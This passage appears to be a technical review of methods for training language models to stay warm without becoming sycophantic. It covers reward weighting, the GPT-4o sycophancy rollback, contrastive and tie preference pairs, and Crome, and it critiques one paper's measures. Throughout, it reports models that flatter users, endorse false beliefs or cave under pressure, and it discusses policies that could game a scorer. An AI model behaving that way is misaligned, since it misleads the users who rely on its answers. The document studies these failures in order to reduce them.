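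However, mixing policies does not remove the link between traits. Without the negative policy, the formula gives exactly the policy that is best for the weighted reward $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k$. In the Gaussian illustration, a policy trained on warmth alone gains $1/\beta$ in warmth and $0.6/\beta$ in sycophancy, while one trained only against sycophancy loses $1/\beta$ in sycophancy and $0.6/\beta$ in warmth. Mixing them with coefficients of 0.625 and 0.375 leaves sycophancy unchanged and raises warmth by $0.4/\beta$. Training on the weighted reward $0.625 \times \text{warmth} - 0.375 \times \text{sycophancy}$ would give the same result. Any advantage of mixing policies over weighting rewards must come from easier optimisation, the negative policy, or the freedom to choose the balance later.

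### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a change to the mixture of rewards may have made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April, which took about a day.

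OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. The model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

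OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

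In a weighted sum, two new signals can together reverse the primary reward's preference between two answers, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an agreeing answer 0.4 lower than a correcting one, and that two new signals each score it 0.3 higher. With either new signal alone, the agreeing answer is still 0.1 behind. With both, it is 0.2 ahead, so testing each signal separately would miss the reversal.

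OpenAI did not publish the weights or compare models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so readers cannot tell from its account what effect that signal had. Repeating the training with each change removed in turn, and measuring sycophancy each time, would isolate the effect. The user trial could not have replaced this test, because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in these trials, and a model trained to earn them could look better because it had become more agreeable.

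## Contrastive training data: pairs that differ in one trait

Weights, limits and gradient corrections can only use existing scores. A developer can also intervene earlier by changing the answers a reward model or policy learns from. Contrastive data separates traits through the training examples, rather than through an extra loss term like the one ODIN used to separate length from quality.

A contrastive pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ in one trait, with a label marking the better one. Answers A and B to the antibiotics prompt are a contrastive pair because both offer the same sympathy, but A corrects the false belief and B endorses it. An ordinary preference pair has the same format, but its answers can differ in any number of ways. For example, B is warm and sycophantic, while C is cool and truthful. A one-sided demonstration is a single good answer to imitate, such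 as A. A tie pair is two responses that differ only in something irrelevant and are labelled equally good.

### Which pairs determine which weight

Suppose a reward model can use only two features of an answer:

$$r = a \cdot \text{warmth} + b \cdot \text{sycophancy}$$

Each trait is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not, so A scores $a$, B scores $a+b$, C scores 0 and D, the cool answer that endorses the error, scores $b$. Raters compare only B and C, and prefer B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two rewards is the log-odds of preferring B, $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, so $a+b = 1.39$.

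The data determine only the sum $a + b = 1.39$. A reward for warmth alone ($a = 1.39$, $b = 0$) fits perfectly, and so does a reward for agreement alone ($a = 0$, $b = 1.39$). More ratings of B against C would not distinguish them. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, $a = b = 0.69$, which rewards sycophancy as much as warmth. With the starting mix used earlier and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under this reward model is warm in 78% of answers and sycophantic in 78%.

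Suppose we add the contrastive pair A and B, and raters prefer A 80% of the time. The gap between A and B is $-b$, so $b = -1.39$, and therefore $a = 2.77$. The best policy is now warm in 98% of answers and sycophantic in 11%.

| Pair | Gap in reward | What the pair determines |
|---|---|---|
| A over C, or B over D | $a$ | the weight on warmth |
| B over A, or D over C | $b$ | the weight on sycophancy |
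| B over C | $a+b$ | only the sum |
| A over D | $a-b$ | only the difference |

Any two rows of the table with different gaps determine both weights, so B–C and A–D pairs would suffice here without any contrastive pairs. But real answers vary in far more than two traits, and changing one trait at a time makes it much easier to know which weights the data determine. Traits may also interact in real rewards. If raters forgive an endorsed error more readily in a warm answer, sycophancy has one weight among warm answers and another among cool ones, so a developer needs both A–B and C–D pairs.

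If raters instead label A and B a tie, then $b = 0$ and $a = 1.39$, and sycophancy still rises from 30% to 60%, as it did earlier under a reward for warmth alone. Tie pairs can remove a reward for a neighbouring trait, but keeping that trait constant may require a preference against it.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Ordinary preference data contain many kinds of pair, so the weights are rarely as undetermined as in the example. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed what DPO then learns about features that are irrelevant to quality. They assumed a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features of an answer. For small updates, the change in its weights, $\tilde\theta$, satisfies

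$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of those differences. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because differences in it correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more data from that distribution doesn't remove the weight.

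The two contributions can also cancel. If raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on quality alone, and the features capture quality fully, ordinary logistic regression gives the irrelevant feature a weight of zero once the data are large and varied enough. Lasting weight on sycophancy therefore has a more specific cause, which more data of the same kind won't fix: raters may actually reward it, the features may miss part of what makes an answer good, or the pairs may vary too little, as with B and C alone.

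### How developers make the pairs

One method is to instruct a language model to rewrite an answer, changing only a single trait. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives prompts for adding sycophancy to an answer and for removing it. Its procedure for building training data takes pairs in which neither response shows the target bias and adds the bias to the rejected response.

The sycophancy prompt asks for more agreement, including by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, and the reverse prompt removes such text. The reverse prompt might delete "that sounds like a hard week" from answer A, even though that answer already corrects the error. The resulting pair would teach a model to avoid warmth. For these traits, the instruction should name the endorsement of the false claim and tell the rewriter to keep the sympathy.

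Another method gives the same model two opposing instructions, such as "be kind and correct mistakes" and "be kind and go along with mistakes". This doesn't require an existing answer, but two answers written from scratch usually also differ in length, structure and detail.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and GPT-4-turbo improve each answer while changing as little as possible. In their method, CLAIR, the revision is the preferred answer and the original is the rejected one. They compared the resulting dataset with one in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch.

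The best checkpoint trained on the revisions gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, while the best checkpoint trained with the same objective on the answers written from scratch lost 1.70. A strong model wrote the preferred answers in both datasets, so the closer match between the two answers within each revised pair probably explains much of the gap. Even so, the revised answers shared only 43% of their distinct tokens with the originals, and the model had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the pairs differ in general quality rather than in one trait.

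### From pairs to a reward model or a policy

A reward model learns from contrastive pairs through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie pair with reward gap $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 0.92 when they differ by 1.39. A trainer who uses DPO can get the same effect by choosing the winner of each tie at random.

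DPO can also train the policy on contrastive pairs directly, and the arithmetic shows why a close match helps. Answers A and B both begin with the sentence of sympathy, $s$. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the shared beginning cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi(\mathrm{A} \mid x)}{\pi(\mathrm{B} \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(\text{correction} \mid x, s)}{\pi(\text{endorsement} \mid x, s)}$$

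The loss pushes the policy to follow the sympathy with the correction, without rewarding or penalising the sympathy itself. With B and C, the openings differ, so DPO trains on that difference too. A shared opening cancels exactly only in the loss. The same weights produce both parts of the answer, so an update can still change the probability of the opening indirectly.

### Crome: contrastive and tie pairs together

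Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on both kinds of pair in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, assumes that a developer can list what makes an answer good but not every irrelevant feature that correlates with people's choices.

Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies the attributes that determine answer quality for a given question, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. It degrades good answers and improves weak ones. Each pair contains an original answer and its rewrite, with the better version marked as preferred. Srivastava and colleagues call these pairs causal augmentations.

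The rewrites can also make unintended changes. A clearer answer may be longer, and a reward model could then learn to reward length. To prevent this, Crome also attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair counts as a tie even though the answers still differ in length. Crome does the same with the original preference pairs. The researchers call these ties neutral augmentations.

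A reward model trained on the original data then scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that this model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The final reward model trains on the original pairs, the causal pairs and the ties, with equal weight on the two losses.

Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier data augmentation method. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. A pairwise model directly predicts which of two answers wins, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately.

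| Base model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome improved on RRM mostly in safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2-9B, safety accuracy rose by 12.4 points for the pairwise model and 10.9 points for the Bradley-Terry model. On difficult chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six settings.

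Another benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model did better with Crome on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's choice won 45% of the time, RRM's won 22%, and the rest were ties.

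Replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, reduced Crome's RewardBench average to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%. The method therefore doesn't depend entirely on a very strong rewriter.

Srivastava and colleagues also made ties by paraphrasing an answer, or by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. Adding any kind of tie gave better results than using causal pairs alone. Ties made with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, while the content-matched ones did best on reWordBench. They prefer using unrelated questions because this requires no further rewriting, and a rewrite meant to change only style can also change content.

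A developer training for warmth would have to adapt this method. Attaching A and C to an unrelated question creates a tie between a warm answer and a cool one, which teaches the reward model to give no credit for warmth in irrelevant answers. That is reasonable, but the model may also stop giving credit for warmth in relevant answers, which would weaken the target trait. The developer could leave out ties that differ in warmth. Neither benchmark measures warmth or sycophancy, so the results show that the method reduces reliance on irrelevant features in general, not that it separates these two traits.

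### Choosing which ties to train on

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested tie pairs in DPO on a task in which a language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. The ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality that differed strongly in the irrelevant features.

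| Training data | Same correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With tie pairs | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The problem appeared only in the tests with changed correlations; ordinary test accuracy was the same with and without ties.

Ties cost computation, and some have little effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out which ones to keep. They first train a policy on the preference pairs alone, then measure the margin $m$ that its implicit reward assigns to each tie. If $d$ is the difference in irrelevant features between the two responses, the gradient of the tie loss with respect to the weights on those features is

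$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

When the policy already scores two tied responses equally, the margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. A large margin means the policy strongly prefers one of two equally good responses.

The exact benefit of a tie also depends on the direction of $d$, because correcting one irrelevant feature can increase reliance on another. Calculating this benefit requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Keeping the ties with the largest margins takes less computation, because it requires only the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each response. The researchers prove that this is the best rule based on margins alone if the feature differences follow a certain Gaussian distribution.

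The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on a hotel task and on a safety task in which the safer response usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for the hotel task and 68.4% for the emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen by margin gave higher accuracy than 750 chosen at random.

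These experiments assume that a pool of reliable ties exists. A program can strip the emojis from a response without affecting its quality, but it can't strip out sycophancy this way. Answers A and B are not a tie, because endorsing a false belief makes an answer worse. A suitable tie would pair two responses to a user who is right, one that opens with "You're right" and one that states the same fact without the phrase. Training on such ties would reduce any reward for the wording of agreement, but training would still have to include A–B pairs to make the model reject false claims.

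### Making the user's opinion uninformative

An early method, from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), used demonstrations with no rejected answers, so the contrast was between prompts rather than between answers. The researchers turned examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true. The answer to imitate depended only on whether the claim was true, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

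A model can learn the rule only from claims whose truth it already knows. Otherwise the correct answers look random, and the model may learn to agree or disagree at random. Wei and colleagues therefore asked each model about 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and removed the ones it got wrong. They then fine-tuned four Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on five parts synthetic data to one part ordinary instruction data.

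On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The researchers also tested the models on false sums that the user claimed to believe. The larger models had tended to agree with the user, but after training they rejected the sums almost every time, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing. The 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically when the researchers skipped the filter.

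The training answers were only "agree" or "disagree", so the data contain no information about warmth. A model trained on a mix of these answers and a warmth dataset could learn to be warm in conversation and honest in quizzes, but not both at once. Warm answers to the same prompts would be better for teaching the two together. Shi and colleagues' adaptive training data, which was firm about users' mistakes, is a partial step towards this.

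### Anthropic's training on relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more recent use of paired responses, in a production model. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which users asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier marked 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of the ones about relationships. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

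Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. Anthropic thinks pushback has this effect because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and a one-sided account makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure.

Anthropic created synthetic scenarios based on common forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a large amount of one-sided detail. The model being trained wrote two responses to each scenario. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Anthropic does not name the training algorithm in the post.

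Anthropic evaluated the new models by having them continue conversations that had already turned sycophantic, as in its December 2025 post. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new scenarios were about relationships.

Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed, because many things changed between the two models and it did not train a version of Opus 4.7 without the data. The method is also less targeted than a contrastive pair, because two sampled responses can differ in many ways and a grade for following a whole constitution covers many traits. Anthropic reports no measurement of warmth, so the lower rate could have come with colder answers.

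### Rewrites that change several traits

Suppose a rewriter removes the endorsement from answer B but also removes half of its warmth. The developer believes that only sycophancy has changed and uses these pairs to train the earlier two-feature reward model, with the rewritten answer winning 80% of the time. With no other data, the smallest-weight solution is −1.11 for sycophancy and −0.55 for warmth, so the reward penalises warmth even though the developer wanted a warmer model.

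Developers can score both answers in each pair for every trait that matters and discard pairs with unwanted differences, but this catches only the differences they thought to measure. Adding pairs that differ only in warmth directly supplies the missing information about which trait to reward.

Some differences between paired responses can't be seen by looking at any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged the answer and measured how often the model switched to a wrong one. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

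In half of the main DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 new training runs with different pairs of models, the difference in sycophancy between the two models explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

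Reading the data would not have revealed this increase, because when exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that an attribution method ranked as most responsible had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so most of it came from the contrast between the two models.

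Blank and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, but their result matters for anyone who makes pairs with a rewriter. CLAIR always uses the stronger model's text as the preferred answer, so training may reinforce that model's other habits along with the intended improvement. Crome uses rewritten text as the preferred answer when the rewrite improves the original and as the rejected answer when it degrades the original, which should offset part of this effect. Having one model write both answers avoids differences between models.

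### Graders who share the bias

A contrastive pair isolates the grader's judgement of one trait, but that judgement may be wrong. If raters prefer the sycophantic answer B to A 60% of the time, the weights in the example become 0.41 for sycophancy and 0.98 for warmth. The reward then still favours sycophancy, even though the data correctly separate it from warmth.

Ties have the same limit, because someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. In the comments on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the first tie-training paper, someone replying concedes that the method can't go beyond the best available judgement of quality. It can only reduce reliance on features that a more careful judge would ignore.

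Developers can avoid this problem by labelling each pair according to how they made it. When a developer makes one answer endorse a claim known to be false, no one has to decide afterwards which answer is better. This works for medicine or arithmetic but not for most relationship advice, where Anthropic had to use a copy of Claude as the grader. That grader may share Claude's tendency to side with the user, though written principles give it a standard other than its own preference.

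### When DPO lowers the probability of both answers

Even with perfect pairs and labels, DPO may not make the preferred answer more common. Its loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer, A, a probability of 10% and the rejected answer, B, 20%. Raising A to 50% while B stays at 20% multiplies the ratio of A to B by five. Lowering A to 5% and B to 2% also multiplies it by five, so the loss is identical. In the second case, the two warm answers fall from a combined 30% to 7%, and the remaining 93% goes to answers outside the pair.

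D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed a version of this. Early in training, DPO gave relatively high implicit rewards to both answers in held-out pairs, but later the rewards became low. They proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), which also specifies the direction in which each probability should move. Its APO-zero variant uses the loss

$$-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, of the preferred and rejected answers. The first term favours raising the preferred answer's probability above its starting value, and the second favours lowering the rejected one's. Another variant, APO-down, lowers both but lowers the rejected answer more, for datasets whose preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes.

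On the CLAIR pairs, the best DPO checkpoint gained 0.55 points on MixEval-Hard and the best APO-zero checkpoint gained 7.65. On a later version of the benchmark, with different questions, the gains were closer, at 5.05 for DPO and 5.95 for APO-zero. The right objective depends on the data. For pairs like A and B, where the developer wants more warm, honest answers as well as fewer sycophantic ones, APO-zero fits better than DPO. A trainer using either should track the probability of the preferred answers on held-out prompts, because the loss can fall without the model becoming more likely to write them.

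## Experiments that split the reward into several terms

In April 2026, Mohsin and colleagues combined contrastive data with a reward split into several terms to make models less sycophantic. Six months later, Shi and colleagues used a reward centred on empathy to make a model more empathetic. Neither experiment tried to raise the target trait, empathy, while also lowering the neighbouring trait, sycophancy.

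### Separating pressure from evidence

Let $r(P, C, q)$ be a model's answer to question $q$ when the prompt contains a passage of evidence $C$ and some social pressure $P$, such as a user's claim to be an expert. Mohsin and colleagues want the answer to meet two conditions. Pressure independence means that adding pressure doesn't change the answer's position:

$$r(P, C, q) \approx r(\varnothing, C, q)$$

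Evidence responsiveness means that the position does change if another passage, $C'$, supports the opposite conclusion:

$$r(P, C, q) \not\approx r(P, C', q)$$

A model can meet one condition without the other. For example, a model that argues against universal basic income whatever the prompt contains resists all pressure from supporters but ignores the evidence. A reward for disagreeing with the user could produce such a model.

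To build the dataset, a language model writes a question, two opposing opinions and a passage of evidence supporting each opinion. In the basic income example, one passage describes a Finnish pilot whose recipients reported higher wellbeing and kept working. The other cites estimates that such programmes reduce labour supply by 10% to 15%. The model then answers the question from each passage with no pressure, and these two baseline answers serve as references.

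The researchers used a language-inference model, which scores whether one text entails or contradicts another, to check that the baselines disagreed. They discarded a question if its baselines still scored below 0.40 for contradiction after five retries. The 800 questions they accepted had an average contradiction score of 0.957.

The user supports basic income in every prompt and applies one of three levels of pressure by speaking as a student, an economist with years of experience, or a Nobel laureate. Combining these levels with two passages gives six prompts per question.

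The opposed passages act as a contrastive pair. When the evidence supports the user's opinion, the same answer follows the evidence and agrees with the user, so those prompts cannot distinguish a reward for using evidence from a reward for agreeing. When the evidence contradicts the user, the two rewards favour different answers. Wei and colleagues used the same idea when they made the user's opinion independent of the truth, but their models had to know the truth already, whereas here the prompt supplies it.

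### The five terms and the two training phases

| Term | What it scores | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | whether the answer keeps the position of the pressure-free baseline | giving in to authority |
| Context fidelity | whether the answer agrees with the baseline for the evidence in the prompt | ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency | whether the answer contradicts that baseline, when the evidence opposes the user | siding with the user against the evidence |
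| Agreement suppression (subtracted) | hedging phrases and support for the user's opinion | vague or flattering answers |
| Factual correctness | the same formula as context fidelity, for factual questions | wrong answers |

The first three terms all compare the answer with the same baseline, so they overlap much more than heads for warmth and sycophancy would. The agreement penalty also takes points from correct answers in the half of the prompts where the evidence supports the user's opinion, and the other terms have to outweigh that loss.

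In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a separate sycophancy score from a learned reward. Mohsin and colleagues later described their own method as the first to reduce sycophancy by decomposing the reward, but its newer parts are the number of terms and the dataset built to match them.

The researchers first run supervised fine-tuning on the pressure-free baselines, then train with GRPO, using the weighted sum of the five terms as the reward. They add the terms before normalising, whereas GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately.

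Their first GRPO run failed because no reward term measured answer length. Average length fell below 60 tokens before the end of the first pass through the data, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose to 0.74. Very short answers all earned similarly low rewards, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. The researchers fixed this by giving zero reward to any answer under 60 words. Llama-3.1-8B's final answers then averaged about 271 tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.004.

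### What happens when one term is missing

Mohsin and colleagues report four measures. Pressure shift is how far an answer's position moves under pressure, and the agreement score counts hedging and support for the user's opinion. They treat low values of both as good. Evidence match is how well the answer fits the evidence in its prompt, and evidence change is how much the answer differs when the evidence is reversed. They treat high values of these two as good.

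They retrained Llama-3.1-8B with each term removed in turn.

| Reward | Pressure shift | Evidence match | Evidence change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| No pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| No context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| No position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| No agreement suppression | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
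| No factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing a reward term mostly worsens one measure. Without the agreement penalty, for example, the agreement score rises from 0 to 0.287, while the other three scores barely change. This suggests that each term controls a separate behaviour.

The untrained model's agreement score was also 0, so the other four reward terms apparently created the fault during training, and the penalty prevented it. Because of this interference between reward terms, testing only the starting model would not have shown that the penalty was needed.

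The supervised phase had a large side effect of its own, as the measures at each stage show.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Pressure shift | Evidence match | Evidence change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0297 | 0.0907 | 0.3000 | 0.000 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.1432 | 0.1042 | −0.7751 | 0.000 |
| After GRPO | 0.0312 | 0.1821 | 0.4214 | 0.000 |

The paper's table shows that pressure shift became almost five times as large after supervised fine-tuning, although the text describes a modest improvement. GRPO then reduced it to slightly above its starting value. DeepSeek-R1's pressure shift also rose, from 0.0143 to 0.1187, but finished at 0.0098, below its starting value. Examples of good answers given without pressure evidently did not teach either model to withstand pressure.

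### Problems with the measures

Most of the reward and most of the measures come from the same kind of language-inference score. A policy that learned to write text that scores well would therefore improve on both, even if people found its answers no less sycophantic. Mohsin and colleagues argue that if the policy were exploiting the scorer, removing any term would worsen every measure at once. But each term uses the scorer to compare different texts or detect a different relation, so a policy could exploit the scorer's errors in one comparison and not in another. The ablation shows that the model responds to each term, but it can't show whether the scores measure the qualities they are named after.

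The researchers tested the measures on artificial answers. In one set, every answer repeated the pressure-free baseline, to simulate perfect resistance. In another, every answer asserted the user's opinion in agreeable language, whatever the evidence.

| Artificial answers | Pressure shift | Evidence match | Evidence change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly resistant | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
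| Completely sycophantic | 0.0752 | 0.7478 | 0.7735 | 0.0083 |

They report that all their checks passed, but the checks covered only the order of the scores. The agreement score of the sycophantic set should by definition be near 1, because every answer supports the user's opinion, but it was 0.0083. The ablation's score of 0.287 is 35 times the score for total sycophancy, so it probably reflects hedging, which the same measure also counts. Pressure shift also looks too small. Half of the sycophantic answers contradict their baseline outright, so the score should be roughly 0.5 if the measure compares answers with and without pressure.

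The evidence measures have a more serious problem, because the paper defines each in two ways. In the worked example, evidence match is the agreement between an answer and the baseline for its own evidence, so higher is better. In the validation, it is the similarity between answers to opposite evidence, so higher is worse, which is why the sycophantic set scores 0.75 there. The paper marks higher values as better in its main results, but under the validation's definition the rise from 0.09 to 0.18 would mean worse performance.

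Evidence change is similarly inconsistent. The worked example defines it as a contradiction score, which cannot be negative, yet the table lists −0.7751 after supervised fine-tuning. The validation defines it as a correlation, which can be negative, but a higher value then means that the model neglects evidence more as pressure increases. By this measure, the final model is worse than the original.

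The trained Llama-3.1 also has the same four reported values on the factual and opinion subsets (0.0312, 0.1821, 0.4214 and 0), although the prompts differ. This may be a copying error, in which case the actual results for at least one subset are missing.

A simpler measure is the share of answers whose stance stays the same under pressure. Averaged over seven models, it rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. For Llama-3.1 on factual questions, the share falls from 97.1% to 96.9% in one table, but averaging another table's figures for each pressure level gives a rise from 96.8% to 97.9%. The models already held their position on most of these prompts, so there was little sycophancy to remove.

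### The test with suggested wrong answers

The best evidence for the method comes from tests that are less like the training data. One of these is SycophancyEval, a public benchmark that covers several kinds of sycophancy. In its answer-priming test, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the score is how often the model accepts that answer.

| Model | Before | After | Fall (points) |
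|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 55.0% | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.1% | 61.2% | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 53.1% | 16.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.8% | 58.9% | 15.9 |

All five models improved by about 16 points, although the training data contained no questions of this form. They still gave in more than half the time. In a second test, the user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. The models rarely gave in to begin with, and their rates of giving in fell by 0 to 4 points. A third test measures how much more favourable the feedback is when the user claims to own the work, and that gap narrowed by 2 to 7 points.

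The answer-priming figures need an explanation, however. The test had 200 questions, so each rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but only two of the ten rates in the table are, both for Llama-3.1. Averaging several runs or dropping unusable answers could produce the other values. The falls are also all within 1 point of each other, although sampling error on 200 questions is normally a few points for each model. Using the same questions for every model would make the falls more alike, but perhaps not this much. An independent replication would be valuable because these figures are the paper's strongest evidence for the method.

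Mohsin and colleagues also wrote 200 prompts that build the pressure into the question, for example by mentioning what the user's professor believes. The trained Llama-3.1 held its stance more often in five of six conditions. In the sixth, opinion questions where the user was emotionally invested (for example, had argued for a policy for three years), the rate went from 93.4% to 93.1%, a difference of less than one prompt if the six conditions were the same size. So training against claims of authority did not visibly help with emotional pressure, which is the kind a warm model has to handle.

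### Less validation on ELEPHANT

ELEPHANT is a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, where a question often has no correct answer. In *Social Sycophancy*, a separate paper from the *Science* study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much. The original version of their benchmark covers five behaviours. The table gives the average rate of each behaviour for eight language models and, where available, for people answering the same open-ended questions.

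| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language (hedging, suggestions instead of instructions) | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action (advice that only helps the user cope) | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |
| Endorsing behaviour that a Reddit community judged wrong | 42% | – |

A later version measures four behaviours: validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes it, GPT-4o scores the first three on posts whose writers the Reddit community judged to be at fault. For moral sycophancy, the model being tested receives the same conflict from each party's point of view. This needs no judge, because the model's two verdicts show whether it sides with whoever is asking. The paper used 1,000 posts for the first three behaviours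 and 1,000 pairs for moral sycophancy.

Mohsin and colleagues report that training improved validation and indirectness by 11 to 18 points but did not improve framing or moral sycophancy. They think this is because the training taught models to resist claims of authority but not to question a premise.

A change of tone would also explain this split. Only the validation and indirect-language scores improved, and Cheng and colleagues note that these two measures concern how an answer is worded, whereas the others concern its substance. The supervised phase also used baselines from a model told to be direct, state its position in the first sentence and write only two or three sentences. The agreement penalty then lowered the reward for hedging. Both would make a model blunter even with users who applied no pressure. Scoring the model on ELEPHANT after the supervised phase alone would help separate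 these explanations.

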